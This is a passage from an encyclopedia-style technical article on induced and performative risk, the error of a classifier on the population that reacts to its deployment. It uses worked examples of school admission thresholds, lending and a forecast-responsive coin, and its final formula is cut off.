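# Induced risk: a classifier's error on the distribution its own deployment produces

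## A classifier's risk, and how deployment changes the data it faces

Induced risk is a classifier's error on the cases it is applied to after people and institutions have reacted to it. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as loans to grant and loans to refuse. Developers usually choose a classifier by its record on past cases. Once a bank or a school starts using it, applicants may change what they put on the form, and staff may act on its predictions in ways that alter outcomes. These reactions can change the population being classified, so the classifier's record on past cases can be a poor guide to its error on new ones. The term comes from machine learning, but economists were debating a related problem, forecasts that change what they forecast, in the 1920s.

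### Features, labels, loss and risk

Supervised learning derives a prediction rule from past cases with known outcomes. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) introduces it with the example of a teacher who wants to predict from a student's average homework grade, on a 100-point scale, whether the student will pass the final exam. The grade is the feature, X, though in most problems X is a list of many features. Passing or failing is the label, Y. A classifier h takes X and returns a predicted label h(X). For example, h could predict "pass" for every student with a grade above 60. The teacher picks h from a set of allowed classifiers, H, which here contains one such rule for every possible cutoff. Even the best classifier in H will usually make mistakes, because some students with good homework grades fail the exam.

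A loss function assigns a number to each prediction according to how bad it is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so it treats all errors alike, though some errors are often much worse than others. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire means losing a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a false alarm means paying 2,000 kroner for a call-out. Most classification theory still uses the 0-1 loss because it is simple and its average is the fraction of predictions that are wrong.

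That average is the risk. Write Q for a joint distribution of X and Y, meaning a full account of how often each combination of features and label occurs. The risk of h on Q is the expected loss:

R(h; Q) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Q.

With the 0-1 loss, the risk of h on Q is the probability that h misclassifies a random case from Q. Risk therefore depends on both the predictor and the joint distribution, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. The same cutoff can have a low risk in one school and a high risk in another.

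Nobody can observe Q directly, but the teacher can compute each cutoff's average loss on last year's students, which is called the empirical risk. The cutoff with the lowest empirical risk tends to look slightly better than it is, because some of its success is luck, so it is usually checked on students whom the teacher kept out of the selection. The whole procedure assumes, as Seldin's definition of the problem does, that past cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution. If that is true, more data brings the measured error closer to the error on future cases, but if not, more data from last year only gives a more precise estimate of the risk on last year's distribution.

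D_S is the source (pre-deployment) distribution, and h_S* is the classifier in H with the lowest risk on D_S.

### Two ways deployment changes the data

Suppose the teacher announces that only students with a homework average above 60 may sit the exam. A student at 57 now has a reason both to copy a friend's answers and to study harder. Either response changes the distribution of grades. Copying is gaming, because it changes the feature but not the student's chance of passing, while studying is improvement, because it changes both.

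The standard examples come from lending. Liu, Chen and Wei (2021), in *Induced Domain Adaptation*, describe an applicant with $20,000 in savings and $40,000 of debt, whose score has a weight of +5 on savings and −10 on debt. Each dollar moved from savings to repayment removes 5 points and adds 10, so the applicant spends all the savings on repayment and halves the debt. Income and education do not change. It is not obvious whether this is gaming or improvement, because smaller interest payments make default less likely, an empty savings account makes it more likely, and the applicant's net worth is unchanged.

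The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in the section "Environment and Distribution Shift", describes a hypothetical lender whose data link Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. To use invented numbers, suppose 50 of 100 applicants wear Oxfords, of whom 45 would repay, and the other 50 wear sneakers, of whom 10 would repay. If the lender approves only the applicants in Oxfords, it misjudges 5 of them and 10 of those in sneakers, an error rate of 15%. Applicants then learn about the rule and all buy Oxfords, but their finances don't change. The rule now approves all 100 applicants, of whom 45 would default, so its error rate rises to 45%.

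Deployment can also change the data by changing the outcome. Many US school districts use early-warning systems, which estimate each student's chance of graduating so that staff can help those at risk. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, observe that if the help works, students whom the system rightly flagged go on to graduate, and the predictions look like mistakes. The prediction can't change features such as past test scores, but it can change the probability of the outcome, which Kim and Perdomo model as a function of both the features and the prediction. Suppose a student with a certain record has a 40% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and the school helps exactly those students it predicts will drop out. A prediction of "drop out" is then wrong 80% of the time. A prediction of "graduate" brings no help and is wrong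 60% of the time, so whichever label the system predicts, the other is more likely to be correct.

It is hard to say how strong this effect is in real schools. Wisconsin ran a system of this kind from 2012 to 2023, scoring students in grades 6 to 9 using more than 40 features. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on how schools responded. Without that data, an analyst cannot easily tell a bad prediction from a good one that prompted successful help.

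Helping flagged students makes a prediction self-defeating. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate when it expects default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Deployment can therefore change lending data in two ways at once, by affecting whether borrowers default and by leading applicants to change their features. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that the interest-rate effect may be easier to handle, because the bank sets the rate and could predict default separately for each rate it might charge. The bank has no similar control over how applicants change their own features.

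### Covariate shift and label shift

If a distribution can change in any way, past data are useless. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but everything once labeled a cat is now labeled a dog. A learner with only the old labels and the new pictures could not detect the change. Most work on changing distributions therefore assumes that some part of the old relationship between inputs and labels survives, and two such assumptions are common.

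Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the probability of Y given X does not. Suppose borrowers with low debt repay 90% of the time, borrowers with high debt repay 60% of the time, and half of all applicants have low debt. If the low-debt share rises to 80% and both repayment rates stay the same, overall repayment rises from 75% to 84%. If the share rises because people pay down debt, covariate shift requires the people who moved into the low-debt group to repay at the same rate as those already there.

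Under label shift, also called target shift, the share of each label changes but the distribution of X given Y does not. The usual example is an epidemic. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), 0.1% of the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and an outbreak then raises the rate without changing the symptoms. If 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do, a patient with a cough has a 0.8% chance of pneumonia at the original rate and about a 30% chance if the rate rises to 5%.

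Liu and colleagues applied both assumptions to shifts that the classifier itself causes. The assumptions make the mathematics tractable, but they don't cover every such shift. In the shoe example, the repayment rate among Oxford wearers falls from 90% to 55%, so covariate shift fails. Label shift fails too, because the share of good borrowers stays constant while their footwear changes. Covariate shift also fails for the early-warning system, because the students' features stay fixed while the probability of graduating given those features changes. Pure gaming and pure outcome effects, the simplest versions of the two routes, generally fit neither assumption.

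The textbook remedy for ordinary covariate shift weights each past case by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. Estimating that ratio requires a sample of new features, but no new labels. But when the classifier causes the shift, the new features do not exist until someone deploys it, and every candidate classifier would produce a different set.

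### From economic forecasts to induced risk

Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in his 1928 habilitation thesis. According to a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), he argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority will cause economic activity that changes the outcome, making the forecast invalid. He thought this difficulty applied to predictions about society in general, but not to forecasts of natural events.

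Two papers answered him in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani separated public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them. They then asked when a public prediction can still come true.

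In the simplest case, their answer needs only a little calculus. Let p be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g(p) be the outcome that follows once people have heard it. The outcome is on the same scale, so the gap g(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must equal zero for some p, and that forecast comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once.

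The earlier student example illustrates both the argument and its limit. If the school publishes a probability of graduating and gives help in proportion to the predicted risk of not graduating, the true chance might fall linearly from 80% at a forecast of 0% to 40% at a forecast of 100%. Then g(p) = 0.8 − 0.4p, and a forecast of about 57% is correct. But if the school uses a cutoff of the kind classifiers ordinarily produce, giving full help below a forecast of 50% and none at 50% or above, then no forecast is correct, because every forecast below the cutoff leads to an 80% chance and every other forecast leads to 40%.

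Even where a correct forecast exists, the 1954 argument doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how much the public believes forecasts, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

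Researchers only recently developed a fairly general way to find such forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) considers predictions that affect outcomes but not features, and proves, without assuming continuity, that an efficient algorithm can make them match outcomes on average. The algorithm does this by randomizing the forecast. In the cutoff example, the school could publish 50% three times out of four and slightly under 50% otherwise. A quarter of the students would get help, and about half of all students would graduate, as forecast.

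But coming true is a weak standard for a prediction. If an event's probability always equals whatever the forecaster announces, forecasts of 50% and 100% are both correct, but only the 100% forecast is useful for telling whether the event will happen. Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every such test of agreement with outcomes and still explain none of their variation. This is one reason later work considers risk as well as whether predictions come true.

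Machine learning researchers largely ignored this literature for decades, and the field's basic theory continued to assume that models do not affect the data. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; published 2016) is an important exception. Its motivating example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success well until parents start buying books to get their children admitted. The paper models classification as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other changes features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person will change features whenever they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2. The first player tries to classify people correctly by their original features, so every change counts as gaming in this model.

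In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues described how deploying a classifier changes the data it faces, without modelling the game behind the change. They introduced a distribution map, which assigns to each classifier h the distribution D(h) that results from deploying it. The change may affect features, outcomes or both, and strategic classification is a special case. The map leaves out changes with other causes and depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution. They called a model's expected loss on its own distribution its performative risk. They distinguished the model that minimises this risk from a stable model, which retraining on its own distribution gives no reason to replace.

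Liu and colleagues arrived at the same quantity a year later from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on one distribution performs on another. They called it "induced risk" and first defined it as an error rate. Chen, Tang, Zhang and Liu revised the work for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that performative risk belongs to the same category, but say the two differ in what the learner knows. Much of the work on performative prediction lets the learner deploy a model, observe the resulting data, and retrain. Liu and colleagues ask how much a learner can conclude about D(h) from the source data alone, before any deployment and without labels from the resulting population.

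## Induced risk with the 0-1 loss

### The definition

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, define the induced risk of a classifier h as its 0-1 error on the distribution that h induces:

Induced risk of h = P(h(X) ≠ Y), with (X, Y) drawn from D(h).

Here X stands for the features that a person presents after reacting to the classifier, h(X) for the prediction from them, either +1 or −1, and Y for the person's true label, also after the reaction. If a cutoff makes a student study hard enough to be able to pass, Y is "pass" for that student. P(h(X) ≠ Y) is then the share of the population D(h) that h misclassifies. An induced risk of 0.2 means that h gets one person in five wrong. It doesn't tell a lender whether those people are good borrowers it turned away or bad ones it approved. (Other losses can tell the two mistakes apart.)

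The classifier h appears twice in the definition. It makes the predictions h(X), and it induces the distribution D(h) on which those predictions are tested. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out the same double role in performative risk. Ordinary training changes only the classifier, but under induced risk, any change to the classifier may also change the distribution of cases.

D(h) depends on the source distribution as well as on h, although the notation omits it. Chen and colleagues remark that D_S(h) would be stricter notation, since people react from where they already are. D(h) is the distribution that results from deploying h, which can differ from the distribution found where h is already in use. Perdomo and colleagues compare it to the outcome of an intervention in causal inference. Suppose selective schools tend to choose high cutoffs. Data on their applicants would show how strong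 students respond to a high cutoff, but would be poor evidence of what would happen if an ordinary school adopted one.

The definition doesn't specify how long the population takes to react. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the standard setup assumes that the population eventually settles after deployment, which might take hours for drivers using a navigation system and years for loan applicants.

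The two-argument risk R(h; Q) separates the two roles of h. Setting Q = D_S gives the source risk, and Q = D(h) gives the induced risk. Q can also be D(g), the population that has reacted to some other classifier g. A lender measures R(h; D(g)) when it tests a new model h on last month's applicants, who were responding to the old model g. Perdomo and colleagues call this the decoupled performative risk and write the deployed model first, the reverse of the order here.

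### A worked example of gaming

Suppose a school admits applicants by a test score between 0 and 1, and the scores are spread evenly over that range. An applicant's true label is positive if they can do the coursework, which is true exactly when their original score is at least 0.5. Anyone can add up to 0.2 to their score by learning test-taking tricks that don't change their ability. Applicants raise their scores only if it gets them in, and only by as much as they need. The school chooses a threshold t, and its classifier h_t admits everyone who scores at least t.

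On the original scores, the school's only mistakes concern people between t and 0.5. If t is too low, it admits them wrongly, and if t is too high, it rejects them wrongly. Because the scores are uniform, the share of people between two scores is just the distance between those scores:

R(h_t; D_S) = |t − 0.5|.

Once the school announces t, everyone with a score from t − 0.2 up to t raises it to t. The school therefore admits everyone whose original score was at least t − 0.2, while the line between able and unable applicants stays at 0.5. It now misjudges the people whose original scores lie between t − 0.2 and 0.5:

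R(h_t; D(h_t)) = |(t − 0.2) − 0.5| = |t − 0.7|, for t between 0.2 and 1.

Below 0.2 everybody gets in, and the induced risk stays at 0.5.

With 1,000 applicants, a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes on the original scores. After the announcement, the 200 applicants who would have scored between 0.3 and 0.5 all score exactly 0.5. The school admits 700 people, including these 200, who can't do the work. It still rejects nobody who can, so its error rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

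A threshold of 0.7 does much worse on the original scores, with a source risk of 0.2, because it rejects the 200 able applicants between 0.5 and 0.7. After the announcement, all 200 can raise their scores to 0.7, but nobody who started below 0.5 can. The school then admits exactly the 500 able applicants, so the induced risk is 0.

A threshold of 0.6 has a risk of 0.1 on both distributions, but the mistakes fall on different people. On the original scores, the school would reject 100 able applicants between 0.5 and 0.6. After the reaction, it admits them, but it also wrongly admits 100 applicants whose original scores were between 0.4 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 also has an induced risk of 0.1, but there the school wrongly rejects applicants, because the 100 able ones with original scores between 0.5 and 0.6 can't raise their scores far enough.

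The next table gives the risk of the thresholds 0.5 and 0.7 on three populations: the original, the one that has reacted to a threshold of 0.5, and the one that has reacted to a threshold of 0.7.

| Threshold under test | Original scores, D_S | After announcing 0.5 | After announcing 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Only two of the six entries are induced risks: the 0.2 for threshold 0.5 after the school announces 0.5, and the 0 for threshold 0.7 after it announces 0.7. The 0 at the top right is misleading. When applicants have prepared for a threshold of 0.7, all the able ones score at least 0.5 and all the others score less, so a school that uses 0.7 and tests 0.5 on its recent applicants would find no errors. If it then switched to 0.5, it would misclassify a fifth of the next applicants.

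These figures depend on both the applicants and the threshold. In a school where nobody originally scores from 0.3 to 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 has an induced risk of 0, even if applicants react in the same way, because nobody who is unable to do the work is close enough to game it. The induced risk is also 0 if nobody knows the threshold and nobody prepares for the test. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust solution, since information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

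Induced risk depends just as much on how preparation affects the label. Chen and colleagues analyse a similar case, with uniform scores and a limited budget for changing them, but in their model the true label follows the new score. If preparing for the test taught applicants the coursework, those who raised their scores to 0.5 from between 0.3 and 0.5 would become able, and the induced risk of a threshold of 0.5 would fall from 0.2 to 0, even though the school would see the same scores as in the gaming case.

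Chen and colleagues also assume that attempts can fail. In their model, the chance of success falls steadily from 1 for people at the threshold to 0 for people a full budget below it. If the test tricks worked like that and still left ability unchanged, half of the 200 unable applicants would pass a threshold of 0.5, giving an induced risk of 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 would also give 0.1, because half of the 200 able applicants who needed the tricks would fail. The lowest possible induced risk would be 0.05, at a threshold of 0.6.

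### Target risk in domain adaptation

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from someone's work mailbox. The same person then installs it on a home computer, where it may mistake personal messages for spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, measure the error of such a classifier on a target distribution, D_T:

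Target risk of h = R(h; D_T) = P(h(X) ≠ Y), with (X, Y) drawn from D_T.

D_T does not depend on h. Friends and relatives write the same messages whichever filter the user installs, but spammers rewrite theirs to get past filters, so a real filter may face both a fixed shift and an induced one.

Target risk is the special case of induced risk in which every classifier induces the same distribution, D(h) = D_T for all h. Source risk is the case in which that distribution is D_S, so deployment changes nothing.

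The relation also holds in the other direction for a single classifier, because we can fix h, treat D(h) as the target distribution, and apply results from domain adaptation. Chen and colleagues derive their first bound on the gap between source risk and induced risk this way, and they note that it looks exactly the same as the classical bound.

In domain adaptation, one labeled sample from D_T can test every candidate classifier, but a sample from D(h) does not, in general, measure the induced risk of any classifier other than h. In the school example, when the threshold is 0.5, the 200 applicants who game the test all score exactly 0.5. If the population that reacted to this threshold were a fixed target, a threshold of 0.51 would reject all 200 of them along with 10 able applicants, and its target risk would be 0.01. But if the school announces 0.51, applicants will aim for 0.51, and the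 induced risk is 0.19.

### The payoff in strategic classification

The game that Hardt and colleagues proposed comes closer to induced risk, because there the published classifier does cause the shift. They call the player who publishes it Jury. Write Δ_h(x) for the features that a person with original features x adopts when facing h. This best response is the x′ that maximises h(x′) − c(x, x′), where c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′. Jury's payoff is then

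P(h(Δ_h(X)) = Y), with (X, Y) drawn from D_S.

Hardt and colleagues use h for the true labelling rule and f for the published classifier, so their formula looks different. The payoff is the classifier's accuracy after everyone has made a best response, measured against people's original labels. If D(h) is the joint distribution of the new features Δ_h(X) and the original labels Y, the payoff is 1 minus the induced risk. The error rate in this game is therefore a special case of induced risk, in which people change their features in the way that suits them best and keep their labels.

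The school example fits the game if each 0.1 increase in score lowers an applicant's payoff by 1. Acceptance instead of rejection raises it by 2, so an applicant will raise their score to get accepted if the increase needed is less than 0.2. Jury's payoff is 0.8 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1 at a threshold of 0.7.

Many cases of induced risk don't fit because the labels change, as with early-warning systems in schools and applicants who really improve. Chen and colleagues also doubt that decision-makers can usually describe what people want accurately enough to compute a best response, or that people always respond rationally. Their definition needs neither assumption, but for the same reason it doesn't determine D(h) until someone models or observes the reaction.

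Finding the classifier with the lowest induced risk is, in general, at least as hard as solving the game, because the game is a special case. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general cost functions it is NP-hard even to approximate Jury's best payoff. No efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The proof applies even when Jury knows the source distribution, the true labels and all the costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on the same link between the two fields to study how hard it is to find stable classifiers in the game.

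Some costs are much easier to handle. For costs they call separable, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best payoff. A cost is separable if it equals a number that depends only on the new features minus a number that depends only on the old ones, or zero if that difference is negative. The costs of books in the parents' home and of points on the school's test are both separable.

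### Adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is a classifier's error when an opponent alters each input in order to cause a mistake. According to Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, researchers have not agreed on a single definition. With the 0-1 loss, a common version is

Adversarial risk of h = P(h(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ within distance ε of X), with (X, Y) drawn from D_S.

The opponent can change the features by up to ε, but the label stays fixed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) justifies the fixed label by keeping ε small enough that the true label would not change. For example, a photograph of a panda with a little noise added still shows a panda.

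Suppose an opponent can move every applicant's test score by up to 0.2 in either direction. At a threshold of 0.5, the opponent lifts the 200 applicants just below the threshold over it, as they did themselves in the earlier case. The opponent also pushes the 200 able applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 below the threshold, so the adversarial risk is 0.4, twice the induced risk. At a threshold of 0.7, the opponent can't lift anyone from below 0.5 high enough to pass, but can keep out the 400 able applicants between 0.5 and 0.9, so the adversarial risk is again 0.4.

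Every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 has an adversarial risk of 0.4. A school that went by this measure would have no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.5, although the induced risk is 0 at 0.7 and 0.2 at 0.5. The school also could not reduce the adversarial risk to zero. Pydi and Jog note that this is possible only if a gap of at least 2ε separates the two classes, and here they meet at 0.5.

Adversarial risk is still a special case of induced risk, at least for classifiers as simple as thresholds. If D(h) is the population after the opponent has replaced each person's features with the worst ones within reach, then the error of h on D(h) is its adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog show that for some very irregular classifiers, the probability that defines adversarial risk may not exist. Kehrenberg and colleagues also observe that attacks define a distribution map. Their formula differs slightly because it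 uses the smallest change that flips the prediction, which would also turn a wrong prediction into a right one.

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) models both adversaries and applicants as opponents who choose the feasible change that maximises a utility, which depends on the true and predicted labels. If the utility is the classifier's own loss, the opponent is an adversary. If the utility is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, whatever the true label, the opponent behaves like an applicant in strategic classification. Able applicants then want the decision an accurate school would make. The threshold of 0.7 depends on this, because it works only if the able applicants scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 raise their scores.

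If people move their features by at most ε and their labels stay fixed, the adversarial risk is an upper bound on the induced risk, because it assumes the most damaging reaction. This bound can be far too pessimistic. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested an image classifier trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its error rate was 54.5% against an adversary who gains from any mistake, but averaged 30.1% against opponents who gain from only one particular wrong label for each class. With no opponent, its error rate was 20.2%, compared with 6.9% for a network trained without attacks. Training against an adversary can therefore add many errors in order to guard against changes that people with narrower aims would not make.

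The bound fails when deployment changes labels. In the early-warning example, where help raises the chance of graduating from 40% to 80%, a prediction of "drop out" has a source risk of 0.4. The students' features don't change, so ε is 0 and the adversarial risk is also 0.4, but the induced risk is 0.8.

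## Induced risk with other losses

Besides treating all mistakes alike, an error rate ignores how confident a prediction was, although a wrong forecast made with 99% confidence is worse than one made with 51%. Chen and colleagues therefore also define the quantity for an arbitrary loss ℓ and call it the induced ℓ-risk:

Induced ℓ-risk of h = R(h; D(h)) = E[ℓ(h; Z)], with Z = (X, Y) drawn from D(h).

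With the 0-1 loss, this is the induced error rate again. The performative risk of Perdomo and colleagues is the same expected loss in different notation:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ is the list of numbers that specifies the model, such as the weights in a formula. The model can output a score or a probability instead of a yes or no, as long as the loss is defined for that output.

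In the school example, changing the loss can change the best threshold. Suppose again that test tricks can fail, with a chance of success that falls steadily from 1 at the threshold to 0 at 0.2 below it. For a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.7, the school wrongly admits a share (0.7 − t)²/0.4 of all applicants and wrongly rejects a share (t − 0.5)²/0.4. If both mistakes have a loss of 1, the best threshold is 0.6. If a wrong admission has a loss of 3 instead, the best threshold is 0.65, where the error rate is higher than at 0.6 (6.25% instead of 5%) but the average loss is lower (0.075 instead of 0.1). On the original scores, a threshold of 0.5 is best under both losses because it produces no mistakes.

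### A coin that follows its forecast

The standard example with a different loss is a biased coin, from Perdomo and colleagues. Each case has a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and an outcome Y, which is 1 or 0. The model forecasts that Y = 1 with probability 1/2 + qX, and the developer chooses q. The true probability is

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + mX + eqX.

The number m is the coin's bias apart from any effect of the forecast, and e is how strongly the coin responds to the forecast. X could be a student's good or bad record, if high forecasts encourage students and low ones discourage them. When q = 0, the forecast is 50% for everyone and only the bias m remains, so that case can serve as the source distribution.

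Write p for the true chance and f for the forecast. The expected squared loss is

E[(Y − f)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − f)²,

where p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the outcome and (p − f)² from the inaccuracy of the forecast. Substituting p = 1/2 + (m + eq)X and f = 1/2 + qX, and using X² = 1, gives the induced squared loss:

1/4 − (m + eq)² + (m + eq − q)² = 1/4 − 2mq + (1 − 2e)q².

On the source distribution, where the coin does not respond, the squared loss is 1/4 − 2mq + q², which is lowest at q = m. The induced squared loss is lowest at q = m/(1 − 2e). When m = e = 0.2, the q that minimizes the source loss is 0.2, and its induced loss is 0.194. The q that minimizes the induced loss is 1/3, which gives an induced loss of 0.183.

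When X = +1, the induced-optimal model forecasts 83.3%, but the true chance after that forecast is 76.7%, so the model is miscalibrated on its own distribution. The calibrated choice is q = 0.25, the coin's stable point, where the forecast of 75% matches the true chance, but its loss is higher, at 0.1875. A small increase in q from 0.25 adds very little inaccuracy, because (p − f)² is zero there and grows slowly at first. The same increase makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

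No strictly proper scoring rule, squared loss included, avoids this problem for every response. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gets the best expected score when forecasts do not affect outcomes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for any such rule, there is a response for which the best-scoring forecast differs from the only correct one. They also show that if the response is a random smooth function, then under mild conditions the probability is zero that a best-scoring forecast is correct, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

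They also bound the gap between the forecast and the true chance. For squared loss and a yes-or-no outcome, it is at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the coin this is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, which is exactly the gap between 83.3% and 76.7%. If the forecaster's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as desired for two outcomes, but not for three or more.

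A correct forecast can even have the highest loss. Perdomo gives an example in which the induced squared loss is highest at a forecast of 50% and can be as low as 0.01 at other forecasts. This happens, for instance, if a forecast of p leads to a true chance of 0.01 + 0.98p. Only a forecast of 50% then matches the true chance it leads to, and its loss is 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are each wrong one time in a hundred, so their loss is 0.01.

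### The same coin under 0-1 loss

To turn the coin's forecast into a yes-or-no prediction, cut it at 1/2. For any q above 0, the classifier predicts 1 when X = +1 and 0 when X = −1. Its induced error is

1/2 − m − eq = 0.3 − 0.2q.

The error falls all the way to q = 1/2, the largest value that keeps the forecast between 0 and 1.

| q | Forecast when X = +1 | True chance when X = +1 | Induced squared loss | Induced 0-1 error |
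|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 | 0.260 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 | 0.233 |
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The error rate is lowest at q = 1/2, but the squared loss there is higher than that of the source-optimal model. The logarithmic loss, minus the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome, is lowest at about q = 0.306. It is infinite at q = 1/2 because the model assigns probability zero to an outcome that happens one time in five.

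On the source distribution, by contrast, q = 0.2 is best for all three losses. It minimizes squared and logarithmic loss, and the 0-1 error is 0.3 for every positive q. A developer who is unsure which loss matters can therefore use 0.2. Once the coin responds, no value of q is best for all three, so the developer has to choose a loss.

### What the distribution map takes as its argument

The coin also shows that the notation D(h) is ambiguous. Every positive q gives the same yes-or-no classifier, but the induced error ranges from nearly 0.3 down to 0.2. If h means the yes-or-no classifier, then D(h) could be any of the distributions induced by positive q, and h has no single induced risk. The argument of the distribution map must therefore be whatever people react to, which here is the forecast. If people learned only the yes-or-no decision, every positive q would induce the same distribution.

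Perdomo and colleagues make the induced distribution a function of the parameters θ, which determine both the forecasts and the decisions. This is very general, but it allows two models with identical predictions to induce different distributions. For example, swapping two internal units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes θ but none of the predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, argue that only the predictions matter at deployment, so they make the induced distribution a function of those instead. In one of their examples, a social media site automatically rejects posts. Users whose posts score badly are more likely to have to edit and resubmit them, whatever parameters produced the score.

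This approach lets Mofakhami and colleagues prove results about retraining that cover neural networks, because squared loss is convex in a network's predictions but generally not in its parameters. But they need a stricter assumption about the response. They measure the change in the distribution by the χ² divergence, which is finite only if the new distribution puts no probability where the old one had none. The school example violates this, because applicants who game the test all score exactly the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 moves that cluster to a score that had probability zero before, so the divergence is infinite.

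In other cases people see only the decision. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) gives the example of a navigation app that labels a road busy or clear. Drivers avoid roads labeled busy, so the chance of heavy traffic depends on the label. For a wider class of responses, Kirev and colleagues prove that learning from source data is possible if the learner knows how the population responds. Their first proof contained an error, which they fixed by assuming that the shift depends on the classifier's parameters only through its outputs.

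Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study an institution that publishes a set of possible classifiers and privately chooses one. They assume that people are cautious and change their features only if this guarantees acceptance by every classifier in the set. In the first version of the school example, where the tricks always work, suppose the school announces only that the threshold will be from 0.5 to 0.7. Cautious applicants then try only if they can reach 0.7, and only the able ones can. The school can therefore use a threshold of 0.5 with no errors, whereas announcing 0.5 would give an error rate of 20%.

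D therefore depends on the published range, so the same classifier has a different error under each range. The result also depends on the applicants' caution. If those between 0.3 and 0.5 gamble on a low threshold and raise their scores to 0.5, the error rate returns to 20%. In a simulation with two features, Hikri and Rosenfeld reached 88.4% accuracy when people knew the classifier and 99.2% when the institution published a set of three classifiers.

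An institution might announce one model and use another. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) analyzes the coin example for this decoupled case as well as the ordinary one. If people see the forecasts for q = 1/2, the true chance when X = +1 is 80%. A forecaster who privately uses q = 0.3 predicts exactly 80% in that case and has a squared loss of 0.16, lower than any induced squared loss possible in this example. This loss is the risk of one model on the distribution another induces, R(h; D(g)). The forecaster can achieve it only while people keep believing the published forecasts.

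### When a convex loss gives a convex induced risk

Most training methods adjust a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. They work best when the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With a convex loss, these methods cannot get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest.

The induced risk can be non-convex even when the loss is convex. For example, the loss qz, where q is the parameter and z is a data point, is linear in q for any fixed z, and therefore convex. But if the population responds so that z = −aq, with a > 0, the induced risk is −aq², which peaks at q = 0. A downhill search then ends at one edge of the allowed range, which may not be the edge with the lower risk. If the response is z = aq instead, the induced risk is aq², which is convex. In this example, convexity fails when the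 population's response to a larger q lowers the loss.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give general conditions that restore convexity. For a single parameter and smooth functions, the argument is short. Let F(s, q) be the expected loss of parameter q on the distribution that parameter s induces, so that the induced risk is F(q, q). Its second derivative, or curvature, is

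F_qq + 2F_sq + F_ss,

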